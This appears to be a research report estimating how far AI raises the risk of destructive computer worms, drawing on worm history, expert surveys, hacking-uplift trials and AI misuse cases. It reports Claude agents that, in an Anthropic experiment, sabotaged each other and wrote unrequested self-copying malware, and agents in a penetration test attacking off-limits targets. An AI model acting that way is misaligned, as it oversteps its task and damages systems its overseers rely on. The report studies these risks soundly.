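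An AI model can sometimes complete much longer tasks than it can complete reliably. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, compared models with skilled people on software tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then the best model it had tested, succeeded half the time on tasks that took people about an hour, but 80% of the time only on tasks that took them about 15 minutes. Newer models can handle much longer tasks, so these numbers are out of date, but a model's success rate still depends on how long and difficult the task is.

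Evidence on defects is less direct. CodeRabbit, which sells AI tools for reviewing code, looked at 470 proposed changes to open-source software in 2025. It found about 1.7 times as many issues in changes written with AI as in those written by people alone. Many of the issues were minor, and CodeRabbit counted them with its own product. The comparison is also weak evidence about 2026 models, or about code that an expert checks before using.

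A more recent experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026), tested AI agents on a long project. Researchers gave teams of agents 12 hours to build a fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. They tried five Claude models, three sets of instructions and various team sizes, up to 80 agents. All the games were bad. They did not run at human speed, and their interfaces were almost impossible to understand.

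However, agents using newer models worked together much better. Teams of 80 agents using the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but few became part of the game, often because they conflicted with each other. Newer models got most of their changes accepted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did this mainly by having each agent stick to its own files, while Sonnet 5 agents could also share files.

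A bad game is only weak evidence that a model would write a bad worm. Players have to enjoy and understand a game, whereas a worm has no such users. A single agent would also have avoided the coordination problems. But the experiment shows that models can get better at the mechanics of a large software project without producing a good result. Anthropic attributed this to poor taste and said the models still needed a lot of human direction.

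### Why checking with more AI may not be enough

An attacker could ask a model to try many times and keep the best attempt, or ask a second model to look for errors. Both methods can produce much more reliable code than a single attempt, and they are probably the main reason to expect AI to remove many ordinary bugs. However, they only work if somebody can recognise a good result.

They also work less well if all the models make the same mistakes, and Anthropic found that copies of one model behave very similarly. When 30 agents started work on a game at the same moment, 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another test, agents working on similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other. A reviewer built on the same model as the programmer may therefore miss the programmer's errors. If many attackers relied on one model, their worms might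 share weaknesses that defenders could look for, although nobody has shown this.

One of Anthropic's tests produced a failure much like the Morris worm's. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, and they had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. The same failure would occur even if each agent's program were free of bugs, because the agents had not allowed for all of them doing the same thing.

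*Agents of Chaos*, a study of the risks from AI agents, warns more generally that small conceptual mistakes can turn into irreversible actions when an agent has enough access, even if its model is very good at individual tasks such as software engineering. Coding skill is therefore not a reliable guide to how well a model will judge the effects of its code on a large system.

### Agents that wrote malware without being asked

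Another part of Anthropic's August study produced self-replicating malware by accident. The researchers asked three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite one shared program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. The researchers based the set-up on behaviour they had seen in real use, and ran it 120 times for each model, for four hours each time.

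All the models quickly concluded that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They began to protect their own work and sabotage each other's. The sabotage included increasingly aggressive malware that copied itself, though nobody had asked for malware.

Agents using Mythos 5 ended their conflicts with a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement. More capable models did not always behave better during the conflicts. Agents using Mythos-class models often locked the others out before making peace.

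The experiment shows that current models can write self-copying code as a minor step in an ordinary software job. It provides much less evidence about whether they could write a destructive worm that works across the internet. The agents were fighting over one small set of machines, where they already had extensive permissions. Anthropic measured how the conflicts ended but did not report how reliable the malware was.

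The agents' main error was again in judgement. They mistook conflicting instructions for hostility, then wrote code that worked as intended. Someone using such agents to write a worm might get working code along with decisions nobody had asked for, which could make the worm more destructive than intended or ruin the attack.

### The problem of testing

Even a very good programmer needs to test a program, and Weaver explains why that is unusually hard with a worm. Programmers can usually run a program, fix the bugs and try again, but they can do this safely with a worm only on an isolated network, because even a badly made worm is out of control once it reaches the internet. Windows machines also differ so much that code that works on one may fail on another. If Williams is right about WannaCry, the attempt to test it may have caused the outbreak.

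Running a model a hundred times helps an attacker if there is a quick way to pick out the attempt that worked. A programmer can check in minutes whether code runs on one machine, but no test network can fully reproduce how a worm will behave on millions of machines while defenders try to stop it. For that part of the problem, the model's typical performance and its judgement matter more than its best performance.

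AI will probably still remove many of the simpler mistakes. It can review code cheaply and do some of the testing for a person who has no team. A state that wants to hit one country and spare its own allies would need far more than cleaner code, since it has to predict where the worm will spread. Cleaner code would most help an attacker who does not mind whom the worm hits, because that attacker has much less to get right.

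## Who would want to release a destructive worm?

Writing a destructive worm is easiest for somebody who doesn't care whom it hits. It is hard to know how many such people there are, because very few people today could build a serious worm even if they wanted to. The best evidence comes from the years around 2000, when worms were much easier to write.

For that period Halstead and Righetti rely on Johansmeyer's dataset. Its damage figures are unreliable, but it also lists which big attacks happened and when. It includes attacks that had a published loss estimate of at least $800 million and hit what Johansmeyer considered a significant number of companies. He explained in The Loop that he left out the attack on Equifax, which cost $1.4 billion, because it hit only one company. He found 21 attacks since 1998 that met both criteria. Seventeen were worms, and four of the worms destroyed data.

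### The worms of 1999 to 2008

The table shows the dataset's 15 worms from before 2017, with the infection counts and attributions that Halstead and Righetti collected. The counts are rough.

| Worm | Year | Machines infected | Author | Apparent aim | Destroyed data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melissa | 1999 | 100,000 | Individual | Disputed | No |
| ILOVEYOU | 2000 | 50 million | Individual | Disputed | Yes |
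| Klez | 2001 | 7 million | Perhaps an individual | Unknown | No |
| Code Red | 2001 | 360,000 | Unknown | Attacks on websites | No |
| Nimda | 2001 | Over 1.3 million | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| SirCam | 2001 | 2.3 million | Perhaps an individual | Unknown | Yes |
| SoBig | 2003 | Over 1 million | Perhaps an individual | Perhaps money, from spam | No |
| SQL Slammer | 2003 | Over 75,000 | Perhaps an individual | Unknown | No |
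| Swen | 2003 | 1.5 million | Unknown | Unknown | No |
| Mimail | 2003 | 21,000 | Unknown | Money | No |
| Yaha | 2002–03 | No figure | Indian hacker group | Retaliation against Pakistani hackers | No |
| MyDoom | 2004 | 500,000 | Perhaps an individual | Attacks on certain companies, perhaps for money | No |
| Sasser | 2004 | 500,000 to 1 million | Individual | Recognition | No |
| Storm Worm | 2007 | 1 to 50 million | Russian crime group | Money | No |
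| Conficker | 2008 | 10 million | Ukrainian crime group | Money | No |

Four of the 17 worms, including WannaCry, were clearly meant to make money, and two more may have been. Halstead and Righetti list another four (Melissa, ILOVEYOU, Code Red and Sasser) as possible attempts at broad destruction.

The motives behind five worms are unknown. Halstead and Righetti assume that the worms' creators wanted either to cause destruction or to show off, since it is hard to see how they could have made money from them. But people also release malware out of curiosity or by accident. *Perception Shapes Reality* (Johansmeyer, 2024) attributes the 1988 Morris worm to its creator's curiosity.

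### Three people who released worms

Only three of the 15 worms have a known individual author, and none of those authors seems to have set out mainly to destroy other people's data.

David L. Smith of New Jersey released Melissa in March 1999 from a stolen America Online account. Police arrested him six days later, after a tip from the company. He pleaded guilty to knowingly spreading a virus with intent to cause damage, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Creator of Melissa Computer Virus Sentenced to 20 Months in Federal Prison* (2002). The sentencing guidelines called for 46 to 57 months, but the judge gave him 20 because he had helped with other investigations.

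Smith told the judge that spreading the worm had been "a colossal mistake", according to Help Net Security's *Melissa was “a colossal mistake” says author*. He also claimed that the damage was accidental. That claim is hard to reconcile with his guilty plea, although he may have wanted some disruption and caused much more than he expected.

Onel de Guzman, a computer science student in Manila, released ILOVEYOU in May 2000. Nearly 20 years later, a reporter found him running a phone repair stall. In the BBC's *Love Bug's creator tracked down to repair shop in Manila*, he says he wanted to steal passwords to use the internet without paying. He also says he never meant the worm to spread around the world and regrets the damage.

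His story about the passwords is probably true. *AMA thesis writer wanted free surfing on Internet* (Villa and Bagares, 2000) quoted his earlier thesis proposal, which his college rejected, describing software that would steal passwords to get free internet access. His claim about the spread is harder to believe, because he told the BBC that he had chosen the email's title for its wide appeal. Stealing passwords also doesn't explain why the worm overwrote files. Halstead and Righetti list his motive, with a question mark, as either broad destruction or proving his skill. Nobody prosecuted him, because the Philippines had no law against hacking at the time.

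Sven Jaschan, a German teenager, wrote Sasser, which appeared in May 2004. Friends turned him in, hoping for a reward from Microsoft, according to Virus Bulletin's *Jaschan walks free* (2005). The court found that he acted out of "a need for recognition" and not for commercial aims, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Sasser Saga Ends with Conviction of German Teen* (2005). Because of his age, he received a suspended juvenile sentence of 21 months, plus 30 hours of work in a hospital or retirement home, according to DW's *Sasser Worm Maker Gets Light Sentence* (2005).

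Sasser had full control of the machines it infected but did not damage their data. Most of the other worms in the table did no direct damage to data either. The worms of this period are therefore good evidence that some people will release a worm for poor reasons or without much thought, but much weaker evidence that they will choose to destroy data.

Halstead and Righetti distinguish three kinds of harm: harm the attacker intends, harm the attacker foresees but doesn't intend, and harm nobody foresees. A reckless person can cause a great deal of the last two kinds. But if AI enabled more people like Jaschan to write worms, many of those worms might clog networks without wiping any data.

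### Why did individuals stop?

Thirteen of the 17 worms appeared between 1999 and 2004. The four since then came from two criminal groups and two states.

Better defences are the main explanation. Most early worms travelled by email. Microsoft introduced a new email filter in 2003, and by 2004 it was catching more than 90% of spam. The company also began releasing patches on a regular schedule in 2003, and gave the worms as its reason. In 2004 it changed the default update settings in Windows XP, and the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90%.

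Writing malware also became more work. Calleja and colleagues, whose 2018 study Halstead and Righetti cite, estimated that the average piece of malware in their sample took about one person-month to develop in 2000 and ten in 2018. They put ILOVEYOU at two person-weeks and Sasser at two person-months. Halstead and Righetti think the components of WannaCry and NotPetya took at least a person-year of work by developers with state-level skill.

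The decline could still be partly an illusion, since an attack entered the dataset only if somebody had published a large loss figure for it. In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) describes building a newer version of the dataset with 24 events. For one 1998 event, the only source put the loss between $250 million and "several billion". He calls his choice of a figure in that range "loosely ring-fenced guesswork".

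Early estimates from the consultancy mi2g rose much faster than the losses that organisations reported. This is a reason to think that the exaggeration changed over time, though Halstead and Righetti say they found none. Inflated figures would have pushed more worms over the $800 million threshold in those early years than in later ones.

A simple check is to divide the early figures by ten. Johansmeyer's newer dataset has 14 events from 1998 to 2004. Seven would fall below the threshold after this correction, and the other seven are all worms. The dataset has only four worms from the following two decades, even with the later figures left uncorrected. The decline is therefore almost certainly real, though less steep than it appears in the raw list.

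It is harder to tell whether people lost the ability to release such worms or the will to do it. The defences targeted the kind of worm that disappeared, which suggests lost ability. But the will may have weakened too. The Los Angeles Times' *‘Melissa’ Virus Creator Sentenced to Prison* describes Smith as "among the first people prosecuted for creating a computer virus", so earlier virus writers had less reason to worry about prison. Skilled hackers also have better ways to make money now.

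In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers published powerful exploits stolen from the US National Security Agency. Anyone could download them, yet states released both of the major worms that followed. Perhaps individuals still could not build the rest of a worm, or could not do it before people installed the patch. Or perhaps few of them wanted to. Lost ability isn't the only explanation for the decline, but it is still the better explanation for most of it, because the number of worms fell so soon after the defences improved.

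### What criminals and states would gain

In 2005 a spokesman for a German antivirus company said the real threat came from organised gangs planning targeted attacks, not from "dumb teenagers" (JURIST, *German youth gets 21-month suspended sentence for Sasser computer worm*, 2005). The remark has held up well as a description of crime since then.

A criminal gang could in principle make more money from a worm than from a targeted attack, because a worm reaches more victims. But the gang would have to negotiate with thousands of small victims instead of a few rich ones. A large outbreak also attracts police attention from many countries, and it may infect computers in the country that shelters the gang. Conficker, for example, spread so widely that it became "too hot to use", and its creators never used it for a major attack.

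Russia rarely prosecutes its cybercriminals, but it arrested members of the DarkSide ransomware gang after their attack on the US company Colonial Pipeline caused a diplomatic incident. That attack did not involve a worm. Another ransomware gang, BlackMatter, publicly said it would avoid certain sectors to avoid drawing this kind of attention.

States have more to lose, because a worm can hit the country that released it and its victims may retaliate. Paul Nakasone, who used to run the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, said in Axios' *The Big One* that the United States would respond to a direct attack and "not necessarily only in cyberspace". Other governments largely tolerate spying, so a state can use a good exploit for espionage at much lower risk. Halstead and Righetti think a state is more likely to use a destructive worm during a war, when it wants to cause chaos in one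 country and has less to lose diplomatically.

North Korea is the most worrying exception. It is already under heavy sanctions, it needs money, and it has few computers exposed to the internet. However, a worm could hit China, North Korea's main trading partner. North Korea has also made far more money from targeted theft than from worms. The WannaCry worm took in about $250,000, while a theft from Bangladesh's central bank brought in $81 million and one from a cryptocurrency exchange brought in up to $1.5 billion.

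Kevin Mandia, who founded the security company Mandiant, told Axios that he expects a major AI-enabled attack to hit a few specific targets or one industry, since using "the ultimate offense on everything" would waste it. Once a worm spreads widely using an exploit, defenders find the flaw and the vendor patches it, so an attacker can keep using the exploit for longer by saving it for one valuable target.

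This argument probably explains much of how spies and thieves behave, but it barely applies to someone who wants to hurt as many people as possible, or to a teenager who wants worldwide attention. The argument also depends on powerful exploits being scarce. Brokers currently pay $1 million to $7 million for an elite exploit, so an individual who found one would give up that money by using it in a worm. If AI enabled thousands of people to find such exploits, the price would collapse, which would remove the main financial reason for restraint.

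### Why haven't terrorists done it?

As far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has launched a major destructive worm. Several early worms have no known author, but Halstead and Righetti argue that a terrorist group would probably have claimed credit for them.

A lack of skill could explain why terrorist groups haven't released destructive worms since 2005, when even expert criminals mostly stopped releasing large ones, but it doesn't explain why they released none before then. If a student could write ILOVEYOU in a couple of weeks, a group with money and recruits could probably have found somebody to write something similar. Halstead and Righetti are unsure whether any well-resourced terrorist group had the ability at the time, but they say many individuals did.

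Terrorists may prefer physical violence. Halstead and Righetti note that cyberweapons are often less effective than physical ones even for states. The difference is probably larger for a group that wants to frighten people, since a bomb kills in public and is obviously deliberate. Wiped computers can look like an accident or an ordinary crime, as NotPetya did at first.

A worm is also poorly suited to many political aims. It can hit a group's own supporters and the countries that shelter the group. A group that wants concessions from one government needs to be able to offer to stop its attack, and a worm is hard to stop once released. These drawbacks matter much less to a group that regards the whole modern economy as its enemy.

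The academic debate has mostly been about war between states, and terrorism has been a side issue. Johansmeyer traces the debate to 1993, when John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt warned that "cyberwar is coming". Later scholars, including Thomas Rid and Erik Gartzke, argued that such warnings were exaggerated. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote in 2020 that it is "easier to imagine a catastrophe than to produce it". Johansmeyer writes that critics also accused mi2g of spreading fear about cyberterrorism.

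AI could weaken Lewis's point, which is about ability. Better tools would not change a group's preference for other weapons or make worms suit its aims, and these reasons explain better than a lack of skill why these groups did not use worms before 2005. But that record covers only a few years and a small number of groups, so it cannot rule out one unusual group that would use a worm if it could.

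### Estimates of willingness

Halstead and Righetti estimated, for each level of attacker, how likely it is that at least one would be willing to launch a destructive worm within a year if able to. They asked four experts and 13 superforecasters the same question in the second wave of their survey. The table gives the medians, along with Halstead and Righetti's 90% range.

| Level | Authors | Authors' 90% range | Experts | Superforecasters |
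|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA1, hobbyist | 99% | 98–100% | 90% | 99% |
| TA2, individual professional | 85% | 70–100% | 85% | 99% |
| TA3, experienced group | 4% | 2–5% | 60% | 90% |
| TA4, lesser cyber state | 4% | 2–5% | 57% | 18% |
| TA5, leading cyber state | 3% | 1–5% | 35% | 5% |

The figures for TA1 and TA2 are high mainly because these groups are so large. If each of N attackers independently has a chance p of being willing, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a million hobbyists, that chance reaches 99% if only about one in 217,000 is willing. This is why Halstead and Righetti have high confidence in these two estimates. They say that, in retrospect, they should probably have made the number of attackers a separate part of the model.

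The same formula shows how much the estimates for TA3 differ. There are perhaps 100 to 1,000 such groups. The authors' estimate of 4% implies that between one in 2,500 and one in 25,000 of them is willing in a given year, while the superforecasters' estimate of 90% implies between one in 44 and one in 435.

Halstead and Righetti reason that criminal gangs have strong incentives against releasing worms, and that no gang has launched one expecting it to devastate a whole country or the world. They also scale down the rate for individuals, assuming there are 10 to 100 times as many individuals as groups, and get 2% to 17% a year. But by their own counts there are at least 1,000 times as many, which would lower the result to roughly 0.1%. None of this helps much in estimating the risk from terrorists, whose motives are nothing like those of a typical hobbyist. A respondent thinking mainly of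 terrorists could reasonably give a much higher number than one thinking of ransomware gangs.

For TA4, much depends on how one interprets WannaCry. It could mean that North Korea would release more worms if it had the exploits, or North Korea may have learned that targeted theft pays better. Halstead and Righetti lean towards the second view. They also point out that no state at this level launched a major worm between 1998 and 2009, when individuals were able to, which suggests a risk of at most 8% a year. The experts' median was 57%, so at least some of them probably hold the first view.

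Nobody can be sure, because the respondents never discussed their answers with each other or with Halstead and Righetti, and had not seen the pair's own estimates. There were also only four experts, so one person changing their mind could move the median a long way. Halstead and Righetti say they have low confidence in their figures for TA3 to TA5, so their ranges of a few percentage points are much too narrow.

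There is less disagreement about individuals, but the history supports the 99% estimate less well than it seems to. Halstead and Righetti count four to nine worms that individuals released with destructive motives from 1998 to 2005, or about one every 0.7 to 1.5 years. Only two worms from that period destroyed data, ILOVEYOU and SirCam, and nobody knows for certain who wrote SirCam. Two in seven years would mean about a 25% chance of such a worm in any one year. The true figure today is probably higher, because far more people are online and the dataset includes only worms that spread widely. Still, the 99% estimate rests mostly on the number of hobbyists, not on what earlier hobbyists did.

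A probability of 99% is also consistent with either five willing hobbyists or five thousand. The difference matters a great deal for the risk from AI. If a model gave one hobbyist in a hundred the ability to build a destructive worm, and only five in the world wanted to, there would be a 95% chance that it helped none of them. If five thousand wanted to, it would almost certainly help dozens.

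## Has AI let less skilled people do what they could not do before?

No matter how many hobbyists would release a destructive worm if they could, AI adds to the danger they pose only if it lets some of them do things they otherwise couldn't.

Even without AI, would-be attackers can already download free hacking tools and buy finished malware. Halstead and Righetti report that payloads comparable to those of WannaCry and NotPetya now typically sell for about $1,000, and that the other software in both attacks was free. So a hobbyist who gets an AI model to write ransomware saves some money but gains little that was out of reach before. Most of the cost of making the 2017 worms was skilled labour. AI would make a real difference if it replaced that labour, or let people without those skills do the work.

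Few controlled studies have measured how much AI helps people hack. None of those described below asked participants to write a worm, so they show only whether AI helps with related work.

### A trial with the chatbots of 2025

A randomised trial in late 2025 found that AI had little effect. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which RAND ran for the UK's AI Security Institute. About half of the 157 participants could use leading AI models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and the rest had no AI. Some were novices and others had technical skills. They attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked hacking challenges.

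Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI. AI raised the share of novices who finished the easiest chain by 18 percentage points, and the share of technical participants by 5. Novices who solved a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. But the effects on completing a chain were generally not statistically significant, and neither were the differences in speed.

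The trial could still have missed a fairly large effect. If half the participants were novices, each group of novices had only about 40 people, so even an 18-point gap could plausibly be due to chance.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave novices some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, but did not make them better at every step. Refusals also hindered participants. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of that group needed three or more follow-ups. An attacker using a model without safeguards would not have faced these refusals.

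### Agents did much better

A chatbot gives advice that a person has to carry out, but an AI agent can run commands and programs itself. In April 2026, RAND researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agent solved each one in under an hour, and that all of them together cost less than $20. The researchers included no meaningful hacking knowledge in their instructions and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

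Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. That is probably right for these challenges, although no novices took part in the test. In at least one attempt, the model also started with progress that a different model had already made.

A more serious limitation is that nobody was watching the targets for an attack or trying to stop one. Challenges of this kind also have a clear sign of success, whereas someone writing a worm can't be sure how it will behave until after its release.

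Still, this was a big change in less than a year. In the 2025 trial, people with AI almost never solved the harder challenges. By April 2026, the agent needed almost no input from its user. Hobbyists gain the most when an agent can do a whole task alone, because professionals could already do some of it themselves.

*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a trial published in November 2026, tested people working with an agent on a more realistic problem. The task was penetration testing, in which people break into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The researchers paired 40 people who had similar experience of this work, and gave one randomly chosen person in each pair access to Claude Code with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Everyone had eight hours to attack a copy of the same network, and earned more points for more serious findings.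 The researchers also let the agent try once by itself.

| | People with AI | People without AI | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 66 | 27 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Got into the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Attacked targets that were off limits | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The highest individual score, 158, came from someone without AI.

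The agent alone scored higher than the average person using it, but never got past the outer part of the network. Human help seems to have mattered most after the initial break-in. Of people's 1,131 interventions, 31% came while they were trying to extend an attack already under way, and most often they told the agent what to do next.

A hobbyist who started this agent and left it running would presumably have done about as well as it did alone, scoring almost three times the average for experienced testers without AI but failing to get into the internal network. This is a guess from a single run with one model, but it suggests that AI can help a beginner get far before they get stuck at a point where a professional could continue.

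People with AI also made 505 attempts on off-limits targets, compared with eight by people without it. A professional tester has to prevent such mistakes, but someone who wants a worm to spread everywhere can ignore them.

Agents may not explain the difference between the 2025 and 2026 trials, because Yu and colleagues' participants also had more relevant experience and the researchers chose a model that would rarely refuse. No published trial has yet compared novices using a modern agent with novices who have only the usual tools.

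### How much does skill still matter?

Results from a hacking contest also suggest that AI helps weaker teams most. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* compares 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. About 73% of the AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, against 46% of the others. Overall, AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others, but among the top 5% of teams the ratio was 1.69. The best human team solved 36 challenges, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

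Nobody randomly assigned teams to use AI, so the ones that used it may have differed in other ways. The contest's organiser, Hack The Box, also warns that entry-level users can lack the knowledge to check what AI gives them.

Checking an AI's answers matters most when they are often wrong. EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025) summarises an experiment in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. With AI, novices understood programs as well as experts did. But AI was least useful for spotting vulnerabilities, because false alarms hurt people's performance. Models released since then are much better at finding flaws.

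Even so, people who do this work supervise their AI models. Yu and colleagues also surveyed 167 people with experience of penetration testing, and 87% of the 159 who used AI said they still had to intervene to some extent. Unlike professionals, hobbyists often won't know when to intervene.

The trials therefore give better evidence of uplift for people with some professional skill (TA2) than for hobbyists (TA1). The argument that AI gives hobbyists uplift relies on what agents can do alone, which is improving quickly, but only against targets that are not actively defended.

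### What attackers have done with AI

Real attackers already use AI to write malware. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 Claude accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% of the accounts were used to develop malware, while only 6.5% were used to move through a network the attacker had already entered.

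Guru and colleagues also scored each account on how much risk its use of AI created. The share with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain some of the increase. They also picked the accounts they knew enough about to analyse, so the sample was not random.

An attacker's technical skill only weakly predicted the rest of their score. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. Less skilled people were evidently using AI for some dangerous things. But Claude itself graded their skill from their prompts and tool use, and there was no comparison with what they could have done without AI.

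Anthropic has since made a stronger claim. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, includes the heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The table shows the main hacking cases from that publication and the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

| Attacker | What the AI did | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
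| Chinese state-sponsored group, 2025 | 80–90% of the operation, including breaking in and searching networks | Set the strategy and directed the final theft of data | Breached a small number of about 30 targets |
| Lone French-speaking hacktivist | Helped write attack tools and a search engine for stolen personal data; ran parts of the attacks | Directed the agents and published the data | Got into at least 14 of 42 targets |
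| Suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion group | In one case, nearly all the work | Set general goals and extorted victims | Stole data on about 200 customers of one software company |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Searched for new flaws around the clock | Built the system and took part in some break-ins | Targeted about 50 organisations and breached several |
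| Russian espionage group | Ran phishing campaigns and rebuilt malware that security products had detected | Refined the AI's instructions | Targeted more than 20 organisations |

Anthropic is the main source in every case, because only it can see what the attackers asked Claude to do. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the original account of the Chinese state-sponsored operation. The 80–90% figure and the "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible both come from the company, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025) also relies on the company for how few of the targets the group breached. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeats the claim that AI has erased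 the skill gap, but it summarises Anthropic's findings without testing them.

The Russian case has some outside support. Anthropic notes that Microsoft described the same group's method of attacking hotel guests in July 2026. That helps confirm that the attacks happened, but not how much of the work AI did. Anthropic also has commercial reasons to emphasise how capable its models are and to play down the harm they do.

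Even if every detail is right, most of these cases are weak evidence about what AI lets unskilled people do. The two espionage groups had, or appeared to have, state backing, and AI mainly saved them labour. One of the two undergraduates had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another.

The hacktivist is a better example. One person attacked dozens of organisations in about a month and built a large search platform, which would previously have taken a team. But anyone able to direct such a campaign may well have been a capable hacker already. The ShinyHunters affiliates are the closest example of people going beyond their own knowledge. Anthropic writes that operators of this kind often may not understand the networks they are attacking, and leave the details to the AI.

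These cases suggest that an individual professional at TA2 can now do some of the work of a TA3 group. They do not show a hobbyist doing that work. Anthropic says that the cases are not typical misuse and that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers in the table wanted information or money, and none of them released a destructive worm.

### Shai-Hulud

One family of real worms may contain code that an AI model wrote. In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud infected hundreds of packages in npm, a public registry from which programmers download JavaScript code. It stole developers' passwords and access keys, then infected other packages they maintained.

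Unit 42 (2025), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, judged with "moderate confidence" that the attacker had used a language model to help write one of the worm's scripts. It based this on the script's comments and emojis, which AI models often include in code, but so do some people. The judgement covered only that script and does not show whether the attacker could have written the worm without help.

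A more dangerous version appeared in November 2025. If it failed to steal what it was designed to take, it could try to destroy everything in the user's home directory, where people keep their own files. Unit 42 found more than 25,000 malicious code repositories belonging to about 350 users. These numbers measure how far the worm spread, not how many people lost files.

More waves of the worm appeared in 2026. Unit 42 attributed two in May to a group called TeamPCP. The first again included a function that could delete a user's files. In the second, on 19 May, 639 infected package versions appeared in about an hour. Unit 42 reported that a later worm, ChainDrop, infected more than 400 packages and also stole credentials.

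Shai-Hulud had the main features of a destructive worm, since it spread by itself and some versions could wipe data. However, its main purpose was theft, and deletion was a fallback or a threat. It also shows that a worm can spread through stolen credentials, without exploits like those used in the 2017 attacks.

This case is much weaker evidence that AI gave anyone a new ability. On 12 May 2026 the worm's complete source code appeared on public websites, and copycats soon followed. Unit 42 warned that any competent attacker could now repeat the attack. The copycats got a working worm from other people's code, whether or not they also used AI. Each leak like this lets people do more without AI, which reduces how much AI adds to the same task.

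### How many attackers could write the rest of a worm?

In the second wave of their survey, Halstead and Righetti asked about an attacker who already has an elite exploit, perhaps because somebody published it. They asked how likely the attacker would be to do all the remaining work on a destructive worm within 12 months. The table gives the median answers and the range that Halstead and Righetti thought plausible.

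| Level | Authors | Authors' range | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA1, hobbyist | 1% | 0.1–2% | 0% | 1% |
| TA2, individual professional | 8% | 1–20% | 0% | 7% |
| TA3, experienced group | 33% | 5–60% | 5% | 50% |
| TA4, lesser cyber state | 100% | about 100% | 55% | 95% |
| TA5, leading cyber state | 100% | about 100% | 98% | 99% |

Halstead and Righetti assume that everyone at a level is equally capable, so their 8% for TA2 is the chance that individual professionals in general can do this work, not the share of them who can. If it were the share, 800 to 8,000 people could already turn a leaked exploit into a destructive worm. That isn't impossible, but it would then be more surprising that only states did so after the Shadow Brokers leak in 2017.

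Halstead and Righetti have low confidence in their figures for TA2 and TA3, and mostly deferred to the small survey for TA1 to TA3. The history is also inconclusive. After the 2017 leak, an attacker had about three months before most systems had the patch, so the lack of attacks by individuals is weak evidence of what they could have done in a year. However, one developer, or perhaps a group, released a worm called EternalRocks within about a month of the leak. It used seven of the leaked tools, compared with WannaCry's two, but it carried no destructive payload, and its creator's skill level is unknown.

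The amount of work is just as uncertain. Halstead and Righetti calculate that WannaCry could have taken from three to 25 person-months, depending on how many people worked on it and for how long. One professional could comfortably finish three person-months of work within a year, but would need an AI model that made them about twice as fast to finish 25 in that time. AI could therefore matter a great deal to a professional who knows how to do the work but lacks the time, while a hobbyist would also need it to supply the knowledge.

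These estimates are probably too low by now, at least for individuals. The survey ended before Claude Code solved the challenges that nearly everyone in RAND's trial had failed, and nobody has repeated the survey since. The experts' median of 0% for TA2 looks especially doubtful after a year in which single attackers ran campaigns against dozens of organisations, although breaking into networks one at a time is different from writing a worm.

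Halstead and Righetti expect that an AI model that can write elite exploits will also help with the rest of a worm. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose AI enables 25% of TA2 attackers to develop elite exploits but doesn't help them with anything else. If 8% can do the rest of the work, and the two abilities are unrelated, then 2% can do both. With 10,000 to 100,000 TA2 attackers, that is 200 to 2,000 people. If the model also does the rest of the work, the number rises to 2,500 to 25,000.

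The 2% is probably too low, because people who are good at one kind of hacking tend to be good at others. But even if the true figure were 6%, AI help with the ordinary parts of a worm would still increase the number of capable attackers about fourfold.

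## Are powerful exploits what would-be attackers lack most?

Halstead and Righetti think that few individuals given an elite exploit could build the rest of a worm, and that almost none could develop the exploit themselves. They argue that developing the exploit is substantially harder than all the other work on a destructive worm combined.

Their third argument, about zero-days, depends heavily on the claim that exploits are what would-be attackers lack most. If that is true, an AI model that could produce exploits would remove the main obstacle. But if attackers are just as short of other skills, the model would mostly help the few who could already build the rest of a worm.

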